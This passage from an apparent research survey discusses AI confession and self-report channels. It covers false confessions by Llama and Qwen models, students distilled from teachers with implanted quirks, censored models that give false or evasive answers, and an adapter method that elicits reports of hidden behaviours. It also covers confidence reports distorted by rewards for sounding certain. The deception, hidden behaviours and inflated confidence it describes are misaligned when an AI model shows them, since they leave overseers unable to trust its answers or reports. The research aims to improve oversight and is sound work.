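A channel that rewards admissions can also produce too many of them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney and colleagues, 2026) reports a check for false confessions in ordinary models that had not been trained to have the faults in question. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four such faults, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations.

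Rates like these matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose 1 model in 20 has a fault and always admits it. If models without the fault confess 20% of the time, only about 21% of confessions are true. If they confess 2.5% of the time, about 68% of confessions are true.

False confessions can be detailed and convincing. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained student models to imitate teachers with implanted quirks, then asked the students about themselves. Their confession rate varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control student, whose teacher had no quirk, also gave a specific and sinister-sounding confession. The goals it claimed were variations on a stock theme, maximizing engagement and collecting data, and the question largely determined the details.

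A model that confesses more often isn't necessarily better at telling its deceptive responses from its honest ones, either. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models that give false or evasive answers on censored topics because of their developers' ordinary training, not because of an experiment. General honesty training made one of two models better at judging whether its own responses were deceptive, but not the other. The paper suggests that such training may make a model confess more after both honest and deceptive responses, which narrows the gap between the two confession rates. The equivalent in confidence training would be a model that reports lower confidence in all its answers but is no better at ranking them by how likely they are to be correct.

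Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, offer an explanation for such reports. They tested an existing method, Introspection Adapters, which trains a single adapter on many models with known implanted behaviors and then uses it to make a new model describe its own. Its success on seven hidden behaviors ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed, over 95% of its reports described behaviors the model didn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński point out that a hidden behavior may correspond to a direction in the model's activations, but that nothing activates this direction when someone asks the model about itself. When asked a general question, the model falls back on familiar statements about being a helpful assistant.

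Their remedy is to make the link part of the training. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on neutral prompts, and the average difference gives a behavior direction $v_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$. They then train an adapter on general questions such as whether the model responds in any unusual way, with a penalty on its activations $h_\ell$ while it answers:

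$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell} \max\bigl(0,\; \eta - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\bigr).$$

The penalty disappears once the activations point far enough toward the behavior direction, with $\eta$ set at 0.2. Another term in the training objective keeps the model describing a behavior, such as switching to French, in plain English instead of carrying it out. With the adapter, the model gave some correct reports for all seven behaviors, and its rate of false reports fell by roughly half. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced $v_\ell$ with a random direction of similar geometry, the model stopped reporting the behavior, so the content of the reports came from the direction, not from the leading questions. The method needs access to the fine-tuning data, and it still produces false reports.

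### Opposite failures in a confidence channel

A separate confidence channel has to be free of the incentives that shape the answer while still using what the model knew when it answered. It can fail by being too closely tied to the answer to avoid those incentives, or too separate from it to use that knowledge.

Suppose a model acts on a belief of 60% and is right 60% of the time, but its developers have rewarded answers that sound certain. If the confidence channel picks up that habit, it will state something like 95%. Reports picked up distortions from answers in this way both in Anthropic's honest-only block and in Li and colleagues' model, whose admissions became less accurate when it had learned to give false information only in its answers.

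The opposite failure is the drift described earlier, in which a model acts as if it were 95% confident but reports 60%, the actual chance that it is right. Such a report is no longer based on what drives the answer, like the detector that spots cheating from the text without using any information from inside the cheating model.

A calibration test detects errors that the report channel inherits from the answer, but not whether its reports have stopped reflecting the signals behind the answer. A developer who looks only at calibration will therefore keep correcting inherited errors. This can be done by training the channel to match outcomes and rely less on those signals, which risks detaching its reports from them.

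Kutsyk and Zieliński's approach suggests how a developer could tie confidence reports to the model's conduct instead. Researchers have found activation directions that influence whether a model abstains. A training penalty could keep such a direction active while the model writes its confidence, and a random direction could again serve as a control. The resulting reports would follow the model's conduct even where it is overconfident, unlike the reports that Xi and colleagues tied to a correctness probe. This would make them more useful to an overseer than to a user.
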